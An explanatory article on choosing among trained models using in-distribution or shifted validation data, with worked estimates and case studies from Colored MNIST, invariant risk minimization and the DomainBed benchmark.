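# Choosing among training runs with in-distribution or shifted validation data

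## Training runs that tie, and the data used to choose among them

In machine learning, model selection is the choice of one trained model from several candidates. Practitioners need it because training the same kind of model twice seldom gives the same model, and because nobody knows the best settings for a training procedure in advance. They usually score each candidate on examples left out of training and keep the one with the best score. This works well when those examples resemble the data the model will be used on. When the model is used in a new hospital, with a new camera or for a new group of users, candidates with nearly the same score can behave quite differently. Which model is deployed then depends on the examples used for scoring, as does the conclusion of a research paper that compares two training methods.

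### Runs, settings and held-out data

A model such as an image classifier computes its answers from numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters in many small steps to lower the average loss, a measure of error on labelled examples. The simplest form of training, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all the training data pooled together. It is the usual baseline for more specialized methods.

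Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the strength of a penalty on large parameter values. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, describe two nested loops. The inner loop fits the parameters for given hyperparameters, and the outer loop searches for the hyperparameters that give the best selection score. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the remaining choices, including the initial parameter values and the order of the examples. A training run is one execution of this procedure with particular settings and a seed, and it yields one model. Many practitioners also save copies of the parameters during training. These copies are called checkpoints, and each earlier checkpoint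 is another candidate model.

Researchers use some labelled data to fit the parameters (training data), some to compare the candidates (validation data), and some to measure how good the chosen model is (test data). They should not use the test data until the choice is final. They usually shuffle one collection and split it into these three parts, so that all three follow the same distribution, with the same kinds of input and the same labels in the same proportions. Held-out examples from this distribution are in-distribution data. Examples from any other distribution are shifted data, and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

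The shift often comes from a change of domain, which is a single source of data such as a hospital, a camera or a drawing style. Domain generalization aims to train a model on several domains so that it predicts well on one it has never seen. The proportions within one source can also shift, as when a rare combination of features becomes common. Researchers concerned about this kind of shift report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

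Shifts differ in kind, and the kind matters for selection. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the background of a photograph, with density p in the training data and q in the test data. They define two quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two datasets;
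- correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both but go with different labels y.

Ye and colleagues estimated that PACS, a benchmark whose domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, has a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. For a version of the face dataset CelebA in which hair colour is correlated with gender, they estimated 0.02 and 0.29. A model trained on this version can raise its in-distribution accuracy by relying on gender, but it will lose accuracy where the correlation doesn't hold. Ye and colleagues therefore thought it improper to select models for such data by their accuracy in the training domains.

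### Ties and underspecification

A validation score is an estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model answers a share p of inputs correctly, its score on n independent examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.23 percentage points at 94.4% accuracy with 10,000 examples. Two runs that score a tenth of a point apart are tied runs, meaning that their in-distribution scores are too close to show which is better.

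Tied runs might be equally good, or more data might show that one is better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the seed. On the 10,000 test images, the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the variance of true accuracy across runs was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, which implies a standard deviation near 0.03 points. These runs were therefore about equally good, and searching for a better seed was a waste of computing time. Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and testing on a distribution different from that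 of the training data, where runs did differ in true accuracy.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the condition behind that second exception in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally good in-distribution scores but different behaviour elsewhere. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the one returned depends on an arbitrary choice. In their experiments on images, language and medical records, that choice could be as small as the random seed.

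They distinguish underspecification from an older explanation, that models fail in new places because the wrong behaviour scores well on the training data. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks help predict the label, so the model with the best in-distribution score must use them, but they may be absent in deployment. Identically trained models should all share a defect of that kind. Under underspecification, the training data contain too little information to favour the good solution over the bad one, so identically trained models can differ, and a good one may already be among the candidates.

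Finding a difference between tied runs takes another measurement. A stress test evaluates a required behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not measure. It may compare accuracy across subgroups, score the model on data from a changed distribution, or alter individual inputs in ways that should not change the answer and check whether the answer changes.

### Four selection rules

Suppose a team has labelled scans from hospitals A, B and C and wants a model for hospital D. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose among training runs, and Ye and colleagues add a fourth. Each relies on an assumption about future data and is only as good as that assumption.

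*Training-domain validation* is the default. The team sets aside some scans from each of A, B and C, trains every candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pooled set-aside scans. Each candidate requires one training run. The rule assumes that D is similar to A, B and C, and there is some theory behind this assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to a known bound on a classifier's error in a new domain, which adds a measure of the distance between domains to the error in the training domains. If the distance is large, the bound guarantees little.

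*Leave-one-domain-out validation* imitates the move to a new hospital. For each hyperparameter setting, the team trains three models, each on two of the hospitals A, B and C, and scores each model on the hospital left out. The team averages the three accuracies, picks the setting with the highest average and uses it to train a new model on all three hospitals. The method assumes that the training domains and the test domain are draws from one distribution over domains, so that moving from two known hospitals to a third is a fair test of moving to D. It requires one training run per domain for every setting, plus the final run. Ye and colleagues object that with only two training domains, each validation model learns from a single domain and loses much of its data. Because the last step trains a new model, the method can rank settings but cannot choose between tied runs that differ only in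 seed.

*Separate shifted validation* requires labelled scans from another hospital, E, that is not used in training. The team trains all candidates on A, B and C, scores the finished models on E and keeps the best. Ye and colleagues call this out-of-distribution (OoD) validation and say it assumes that models that generalize well to E also generalize well to D. Unlike the leave-one-out procedure, it can compare seeds and checkpoints. But E may differ from the training hospitals in ways unrelated to how D differs from them.

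*Oracle selection* uses labelled scans from D itself. The team scores the finished candidates on these scans and keeps the best one. The team doesn't have to guess how one hospital resembles another, but it needs labels from the target before it chooses. Using those labels breaks the rules of a domain generalization benchmark, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore do not consider oracle selection a valid benchmarking method. They report its results with restrictions, allowing each method 20 queries, one for each draw of hyperparameters, always on the final checkpoint. For a hospital that can label a few hundred of its own scans, however, oracle selection is legitimate.

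Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a stated selection rule, because methods tuned under different rules are not comparable. When they applied the same rules to every method, they found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the specialized methods.

### What a choice can gain

The figures below for the value of a better selection rule are derived from stated assumptions, not measured.

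Take K training runs, and let the true accuracy of a run be its accuracy over an unlimited supply of shifted data. Assume that true accuracies scatter across runs in a roughly normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s_T. Each run also has a validation score, from whatever data the team uses, and across runs this score has correlation r with true shifted accuracy. If the two are jointly normal, a run that scores z standard deviations above the average has an expected true accuracy of m + r × s_T × z. The best of K scores lies on average c_K standard deviations above the mean, where c_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Picking the top score therefore gives, compared with picking a run at random,

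average gain = r × s_T × c_K.

The constant is c_K = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula and a way to evaluate it numerically. The constant grows slowly with the number of runs K, from 1.16 for 5 runs to 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20.

Now let K = 20, with a mean shifted accuracy of 80% and s_T = 2 points. Choosing by a perfect score (r = 1) would gain 3.7 points. Suppose the team has 400 labelled examples from the target. The sampling error of a score is then √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 points, which is as large as the real spread between runs. If the errors of different runs are independent, r, which is s_T divided by the standard deviation of the scores, is 2/√(2² + 2²) = 0.71.

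| Validation data | Sampling error | r | Average gain | Winner's true accuracy | Winner's validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labelled target examples | 2 points | 0.71 | 2.6 points | 82.6% | 85.3% |
| 100 labelled target examples | 4 points | 0.45 | 1.7 points | 81.7% | 88.4% |
| Any score unrelated to shifted accuracy | – | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | – |

These figures are averages, and a single choice can do worse. Under the same assumptions, the run that scores best on 400 examples is worse than the average run about one time in twenty, and the run that scores best on 100 examples is worse nearly one time in five. Labeling more examples also helps more than training more runs. Going from 100 to 400 examples adds a full point, while going from 10 to 20 runs with 400 examples adds less than half a point.

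The last row of the table describes, at least approximately, tied runs under training-domain validation. If true accuracy accounts for a twentieth of the variance in test scores, as Jordan's figures suggest, the correlation between score and true in-distribution accuracy is √(1/20), or 0.22. So even if in-distribution accuracy correlated perfectly with shifted accuracy across runs, r could not exceed 0.22 with 10,000 labelled images, and the gain in the example would be at most 0.8 points. A hundred labelled examples from the shifted distribution would do better than those 10,000 in-distribution images.

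In the formula, r can be negative. If the training data contain a shortcut, such as the ink marks, the runs that rely on it most may score highest in distribution and worst after the shift. At r = −0.3, the run in the example with the highest in-distribution score would do 1.1 points worse after the shift, on average, than one picked at random.

The table's independence assumption is too pessimistic if the team scores all runs on the same examples. Scans that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, shift all the scores together and cannot change the order. The difference between two runs' scores depends only on the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. With separate samples of 400, that difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. If both runs see the same 400 and disagree in correctness on a tenth of them, the standard error falls to about √(0.1/400), or 1.6 points.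 For ranking, this is equivalent to reducing each score's standard error from 2 points to 1.1, and it raises the average gain from 2.6 points to 3.3. The effect appears in Jordan's data, where scores on the same CIFAR-10 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs, compared with the 0.23 points that separate random samples of that size would produce.

### How large r is in practice

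When few or no target labels are available, r depends mostly on how well the order of the candidates survives the shift. This can be measured by rank transfer, the rank correlation across candidate models between validation score and score after the shift. For jointly normal scores, rank transfer is within 0.02 of the ordinary correlation, so it can stand in for r. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) states that selection stays useful under shift only if validation roughly preserves the candidates' ranking in deployment. A shift that lowers every candidate's score by ten points therefore doesn't affect the choice, but one that lowers average accuracy by a single point and reverses the order leads to a bad choice, even with a larger validation set from the old distribution.

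The correlation between seeds' scores on two test sets varies a great deal. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the certified robustness of models trained with different seeds, meaning the share of inputs for which a verification program can prove that small perturbations leave the answer unchanged. For models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robustness on one test set correlated with robustness on another at 0.966 or higher. On a dataset called Mars Frost, the lowest correlation was 0.311. Choosing a seed by its score on the first test set would have kept nearly all of the possible gain on MNIST, but less than a third in the lowest Mars Frost case, and the procedure itself offers no way to distinguish these cases beforehand.

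Even when the shift changes which setting is best, the loss from choosing by in-distribution validation can be small. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six hyperparameter searches for models that outline structures in medical images. In five of them, the setting with the best in-distribution validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. But in one polyp search, the setting that validation picked still had the best average of the four across three shifted test sets, with an overlap score of 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up. In the skin search, the validation choice scored 0.002 below the best setting. When candidates barely differ after the shift, s_T is small, so a poor r does little harm.

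Validating on held-out known domains evidently does not guarantee a better choice for an unknown one. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a rule that took 64 settings, kept the 16 with the best training-domain validation scores, and from these chose the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out accuracy after a deduction for unevenness across domains. Zaveri designed the rule on two image benchmarks and fixed it before testing it on two others, the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita and the car interiors of SVIRO. Over their 14 target domains, it beat plain training-domain validation by 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, but it lost on nine of the 14. Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car model. The interval is too wide to show that the two rules are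 equally good. The new rule also required several times as many training runs per setting.

### The winner's own score

The last column of the table is easy to misread, because the smaller validation set selects a less accurate model but gives it a higher score. With 400 examples, the winning run has an average validation score of 85.3% and a true accuracy of 82.6%, so the score overstates the accuracy by 2.6 points. With 100 examples, the overstatement is 6.7 points.

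The top run's validation score overstates, on average, how well it will do on new examples, because the run ranks first partly by being good and partly by being lucky with the validation examples. The average overstatement is c_K × s_e²/s_V, where s_e is the sampling error, s_V is the standard deviation of the scores, and c_K is a factor that grows with the number of candidates. A larger validation set reduces the overstatement. Scoring all runs on the same examples also reduces it, to about 1 point with 400 examples and 10% disagreement.

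Cawley and Talbot studied this as over-fitting in model selection, analogous to over-fitting parameters to training data. On an artificial problem where they could compute the true error, they chose hyperparameters 100 times, each time using a different random validation set of 64 examples. The chosen models' validation error tended to be well below their true error, and some of the models were badly wrong for the problem. With 256 examples per set, the choices clustered much more tightly around the best settings.

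Their results on real data are more worrying. They compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all input features with a more flexible version that has a separate setting for each feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal settings the flexible version would do at least as well. On a heart-disease benchmark, the flexible version had a better selection score after tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but made more errors on the test data (22.8% against 16.7%). The additional settings had given the search more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

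Cawley and Talbot argue from such cases that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias. They worked with in-distribution data, but their argument also applies to the choice between selection rules. A small labelled sample from hospital D gives an unbiased but noisy score, while a large one from hospital E gives a precise but biased score. In the example of 20 runs, suppose that true accuracy at E and at D have a correlation of 0.6. Selecting on a sample from E large enough to eliminate sampling error would then gain 2.2 points, which is more than the gain from 100 examples from D but less than the gain from 400. The team's choice between the two hospitals' data therefore depends on a correlation that it usually cannot measure without labels from D.

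Whatever the selection rule, an unbiased estimate of the chosen run's accuracy requires examples that had no influence on the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split every domain, including the test domain, into portions of 80% and 20%. They selected hyperparameters on the smaller portions and used the larger ones for training and final evaluation. For comparisons of training methods, Cawley and Talbot also require repeating the whole selection procedure for every new split of the data, because otherwise the comparison favours the method that most over-fits its selection score.

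## Colored MNIST: the same runs ranked differently by different validation data

Colored MNIST is a small image-classification task in which the feature that best predicts the label during training is misleading at test time. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to test the training method of the same name. They set every probability in the task by hand, so the accuracy of each rule a model might learn follows from simple arithmetic. These accuracies determine which model each kind of validation data would select, and that prediction can be compared with real training runs.

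### Construction

Arjovsky and colleagues give the handwritten MNIST digits 0–4 one label and the digits 5–9 another, then flip 25% of the labels at random. They then colour each image red or green so that colour matches the final label for 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, so no model that ignores colour can average more than 75% accuracy.

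DomainBed, the software and benchmarks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their comparison of training methods, includes the same task but uses each of the three domains in turn as the test domain. Its results tables label the domains 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which are the original rates of wrong colours. The dataset description instead lists 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, calls them correlations and names the colours red and blue. Since the results tables match the original paper, the 0.3 is probably an error.

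### A conflict and a tie

Suppose the test domain is the reversed one, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. One candidate model has learned to classify by colour and another by shape. The table gives their expected accuracies, first for the standard task and then for a variant with only 15% of the labels flipped.

| Flipped labels | Rule learned | 90% training domain | 80% training domain | Pooled validation | Reversed test domain |
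|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| 25% | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 15% | Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| 15% | Shape | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the standard task, the colour model scores 10 points higher than the other model on training-domain validation data but 65 points lower on the test domain. Surgical ink creates a similar conflict between validation and test accuracy in skin-lesion images. In the variant with 15% noise, the two models tie on pooled accuracy across the training domains, but their test accuracies differ by 75 points.

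Real models can fall between the two rules. In the standard task, colour and shape indicate different labels on about a third of the training images. If a model follows shape on a random share s of these images and colour on the rest, it scores 85 − 10s percent in validation and 10 + 65s percent on the reversed domain. As s varies, test accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in validation, and the correlation r between the two scores is −1. With 15% noise, validation accuracy is 85% for every s, while test accuracy is 10 + 75s percent.

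Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked out what ERM learns in a version of the task where each image is reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With unlimited data from the two training domains and a squared loss, the ERM model always predicts the label that colour indicates. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, its output is −0.31. With 15% label noise, the output is exactly 0, which favours neither label, so small differences in the sample or the random seed can determine which one the model predicts.

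When the two models tie, a team can add a second criterion without giving up any validation accuracy. One option is accuracy in the worse training domain, which is 80% for the colour model and 85% for the shape model. When validation accuracy favours the colour model, this criterion does too, by 80% to 75%. To get the better model, the team then has to accept one that scores 10 points lower across all the held-out data it would normally trust.

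### Invariant risk minimization

The training domains do contain one sign that colour is unreliable, which is that its agreement with the label changes from 90% to 80%. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to use this. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. The practical version minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in domain e, f is the model's output, w is a number that multiplies the output, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making the output slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that domain.

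With labels of +1 and −1 and the loss ½(f − y)², a colour model that outputs ±0.7 is underconfident in the 90% domain, where the best output is ±0.8, and overconfident in the 80% domain, where the best output is ±0.6. The derivatives are −0.07 and +0.07. A shape model that outputs ±0.5 is optimal in both domains and has zero penalty, but its loss summed over the two domains is 0.75, against 0.51 for the colour model. The penalty reverses this order only if λ is greater than about 25, so the method depends on a hyperparameter that someone has to choose.

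With IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues obtained an average accuracy over ten runs of 70.8% in the training domains and 66.9% in the reversed domain. ERM reached 87.4% and 17.1%. A model given only greyscale images, which therefore could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. Anyone who chose between ERM and IRM by training-domain accuracy would have picked ERM, which scored more than 16 points higher there.

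The IRM settings came from a random search over 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021), a paper on another training method that reused them. The penalty weight was about 91,257. Ranking the trials by pooled accuracy in the training domains would have counted against a penalty strong enough to stop the model from using colour.

A low penalty also doesn't by itself prove that a model is good. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The best solution that satisfies the practical version's condition still uses colour to set its confidence. When colour matches the label only 10% of the time, that solution's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a model that uses shape alone. All three make the same yes-or-no predictions, so their accuracies are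 the same even on the test domain.

### Which validation data expose the colour rule

If colour agrees with the label on a share a of the validation images, the colour model scores a and the shape model scores 75%, so the colour model ranks higher when a is above 75%. A shifted domain with 78% agreement would therefore still lead to the wrong choice. A domain with randomly assigned colours would correctly favour the shape model by 25 points, even though colour is not reversed there as it is in the test domain. Validation data can differ from the test domain and still rank these models correctly, as long as a is on the same side of 75% in both.

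In leave-one-domain-out validation, only two of the three domains remain once the test domain is set apart, so each validation model trains on just one. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in every domain, including the reversed one, where a model learns the opposite association and is right 90% of the time. The next table compares settings that produce colour models with hypothetical settings that would produce shape models.

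| Test domain | Domains left for training | Colour, pooled validation | Colour, leave-one-domain-out | Shape, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% agreement | 80% and 10% | 55% at best | 15% | 75% |
| 80% agreement | 90% and 10% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| 10% agreement | 90% and 80% | 85% | 85% | 75% |

In the top row, a model trained on the 80% domain scores 10% on the reversed domain, and a model trained on the reversed domain scores 20% on the 80% domain, for an average of 15%. Leave-one-domain-out validation thus reveals reliance on colour whenever the reversed domain is available for training. But in those cases ERM learns shape anyway, because the opposite colour associations largely cancel in the pooled data and shape is the better predictor. Training-domain validation confirms this. When the reversed domain is the test domain, both remaining domains have the same association between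 colour and label, so leaving one out makes no difference to the score.

### The results in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM and IRM with 20 random settings for each test domain and repeated the study three times. The two methods have practically equal accuracy, averaged over the three test domains, under training-domain validation, but IRM leads by almost 12 points under oracle selection.

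| Selection rule | Method | 90% domain | 80% domain | Reversed domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

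Under training-domain validation, no single domain has a score near the average of 52, so the average does not mean the models are guessing. The chosen models are about as good as a greyscale model on two domains and follow colour almost perfectly on the reversed one. IRM's runs included much better models for the reversed domain, as its 65.2% under oracle selection shows. By the formula for mixed models, a run with that test accuracy would score at most about 77% in pooled validation, well below a colour model's 85%. The search drew penalty weights between 0.1 and 100,000, so the candidates included weakly penalized runs that behaved much like ERM, and training-domain validation selected such runs.

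Even oracle selection gave ERM only 30%, because none of its settings produced a model that mostly ignored colour. IRM's entire advantage under oracle selection comes from the reversed domain, where it leads by 35 points. The training-domain results suggest that IRM brings no benefit on the task its inventors designed for it. The oracle results support their original claim, but only for someone who already has labelled examples with reversed colours.

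The leave-one-domain-out results are lower than the arithmetic alone would suggest, since ERM can reach 73% on the first two domains. This is probably because no setting makes a validation model learn shape from a single domain. The choice is then between colour models, which score 10% to 15%, and models that have learned almost nothing, which score near 50%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explicitly rule out early stopping only for oracle selection. If the other rules allow early checkpoints, a barely trained one would score highest here, and the final model would be barely trained too. Accuracies just below 50% fit this explanation. The selection rule would have correctly rejected the colour models but also discarded a good model.

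### Changing only the validation set

A more direct test keeps the training method fixed and changes the validation data used to score its runs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, did this without using the test domain. They first trained a network to predict which domain an image came from, given its label. This forces the network to learn features whose relation to the label varies between domains, such as colour. They then paired each validation image with the image from the other class that was most similar in these features. A red image from one class is paired with a red image from the other, so colour no longer helps much to predict the label.

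With these balanced validation sets, ERM's accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 10.0% to 30.7%, about the same as with oracle selection in DomainBed. IRM's rose from 10.2% to 40.1%, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Accuracy on the other two domains changed by less than 1.5 points. ERM reached 69.7% only when the training data was balanced too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposes replacing accuracy as the criterion and selecting the run whose features come closest to a required statistical independence on held-out training-domain data.

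The effect of a selection rule also depends on the runs it chooses from. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports a training strategy that scored 28.0% on the reversed domain under training-domain validation, 57.9% under leave-one-domain-out validation and 60.9% under oracle selection. Leaving a domain out achieved almost all of oracle selection's gain over training-domain validation, which the arithmetic for pure colour and shape models would not predict. But the same strategy scored only 22% to 27% on the 90% domain under all three rules.

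### Is the task too artificial?

The 65-point loss is not a reliable estimate of what a hospital would lose by validating on its own data. Classifying coloured digits is an artificial task, and few real correlations are reversed so completely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it mainly changes what the images look like. They consider synthetic datasets useful but warn against losing sight of generalization in the real world.

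The task's artificiality also makes it informative. With real photographs, a low test score could result from unfamiliar images, ambiguous labels or a weak model. In Colored MNIST, the digits are equally legible in every domain and the best accuracy possible without using colour is known, so a fall from 73% to 10% can only come from reliance on colour. More powerful models do not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of large pretrained image models, and the best of these classifiers averaged 52.5% on Colored MNIST, although it reached 98.4% on PACS.

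Li and colleagues also argue that biased selection of examples can create such correlations in real data, and that researchers overlook them because they usually shuffle their datasets. They simulated this with photographs from CelebA. The model had to recognize whether a person had a beard, and wearing a hat was the misleading feature. When the correlation was reversed, ERM scored 16.8% with ordinary training-domain validation and 37.4% with a balanced validation set. Although the photographs are real, the experimenters created the reversal, so the result does not indicate how often validation and test accuracy conflict in data that nobody arranged, such as scans from a new hospital.

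## DomainBed: nine training methods under three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare training methods under identical conditions. Its six datasets other than Colored MNIST better show how much the selection rule matters in ordinary image classification. The July 2020 version of the study compares nine training methods, while the version published at ICLR in 2021 compares fourteen and has somewhat different numbers. The figures below come from the 2020 version unless otherwise noted.

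### The design

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 rates of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 rotation angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
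| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each of the 31 domains serves in turn as the test domain. On the five datasets of photographs and drawings, training starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This earlier training is called pretraining, and adjusting the whole network to a new task afterwards is called fine-tuning.

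The nine methods include ERM and IRM. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) gives more weight to domains with larger errors. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates a shift from some training domains to others. The remaining four train the network to produce similar internal features in every domain. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances, and MMD minimizes a statistical distance between their distributions. DANN trains a second network to tell the domains apart and penalizes features that help it, and C-DANN does the same within each class.

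For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them by each of the three selection rules. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, initial parameters and data splits, so their error bars include luck in the search, which many earlier papers ignored. One method can beat another just because its 20 random settings included a good one.

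The experiments required training 45,900 networks. Combining nine methods, 31 test domains, 20 settings and three repetitions accounts for 16,740 of them. Most of the rest were presumably for leave-one-domain-out validation, which needs extra runs with a training domain removed.

### The averages

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | Best rival, 2020 | ERM, published | Best rival, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
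| Training-domain | 67.0 | CORAL, 67.2 | 66.6 | CORAL, 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | MMD, 64.7 | 63.2 | CORAL, 65.0 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | MMD, 69.4 | 68.7 | CORAL, 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. This is true of the 2020 results but not of the published version, which repeats the claim even though CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but with only three repetitions, a significance test can detect only fairly large differences.

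The best rival can also change for reasons unrelated to the selection rule. MMD had the highest oracle average in 2020, but in the published version it tied with IRM for last among fourteen methods, at 66.9. Nearly all the drop comes from DomainNet, where its oracle accuracy fell from 39.8% to 23.5%. The standard error of the lower figure is 9.4 points, so at least one of the three searches probably ended with a model that had barely learned the task.

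For ERM, leave-one-domain-out validation did 3.2 points worse than training-domain validation. About four fifths of this deficit comes from Colored MNIST, where the rule favours barely trained models. On the other six datasets the average deficit is 0.8 points. (WILDS, a later benchmark, gave the opposite result for validation on a separate shifted domain.)

### What the selection rule changes

The next table compares ERM and IRM on each dataset.

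| Dataset | ERM, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
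| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Averaged over the seven datasets, IRM trails ERM by 1.0 point under training-domain validation and leads by 0.3 under oracle selection, though the lead is 0.1 when recomputed from the seven rows. This lead depends entirely on Colored MNIST, so it is weak evidence that IRM is the better method when its settings are chosen well. Over the other six datasets, IRM trails by 1.1 points under training-domain validation and by 1.8 under oracle selection. In the published version, IRM trails under oracle selection even with Colored MNIST included, by 66.9 to 68.7.

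On Terra Incognita, by contrast, IRM leads ERM by 0.7 points under training-domain validation, which is within the margin of error, but trails by 1.8 under oracle selection. The order reverses similarly on VLCS.

Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the difference between the rules when all nine methods are ranked by their averages. The rank correlation between training-domain validation and oracle selection is only 0.30, and IRM moves from eighth place to second. Without Colored MNIST, the correlation rises to 0.87 and CORAL comes first under both rules. The choice of rule therefore has little effect on which method looks best on average across the other six datasets, although it can change the order of the methods on a single dataset.

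The selection rule has more effect on how accurate the chosen model is. Oracle selection raises ERM's average by about 2 points, and Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita supply 86% of the gain. ERM gains 5.5 points on Terra Incognita but an average of only 0.4 across the other five datasets. The differences between rules can be larger still at a single camera location. At the location labelled L100, ERM's accuracy in the published version is 34.4% under leave-one-domain-out validation, 49.8% under training-domain validation and 59.4% under oracle selection, with the same range of settings in each case. The two lower figures come from three repetitions and have standard errors of 4 to 6 points, but a team that deployed a model at L100 would clearly have had a lot to gain from labelled photographs taken there.

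### Does selection explain the gains that earlier papers reported?

Later authors often interpret DomainBed as showing that earlier comparisons were flawed. For example, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation protocols. DomainBed doesn't establish this if "protocol" means only the selection rule.

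The selection rule could have produced such gains. If researchers chose a new method's settings on the test domain but ERM's settings on the training domains, DomainBed's 2020 results would show each of the eight rivals beating ERM by 1.2 to 2.4 points on average, and by 3.7 to 5.9 points on Terra Incognita alone. When both methods use the same rule, the largest average lead over ERM is 0.2 points with training-domain validation and 0.5 with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some earlier papers did not describe how hyperparameters were chosen, so they could not rule out the use of test data. But they did not rerun those papers' experiments with the original selection rules, which would be necessary to measure the effect.

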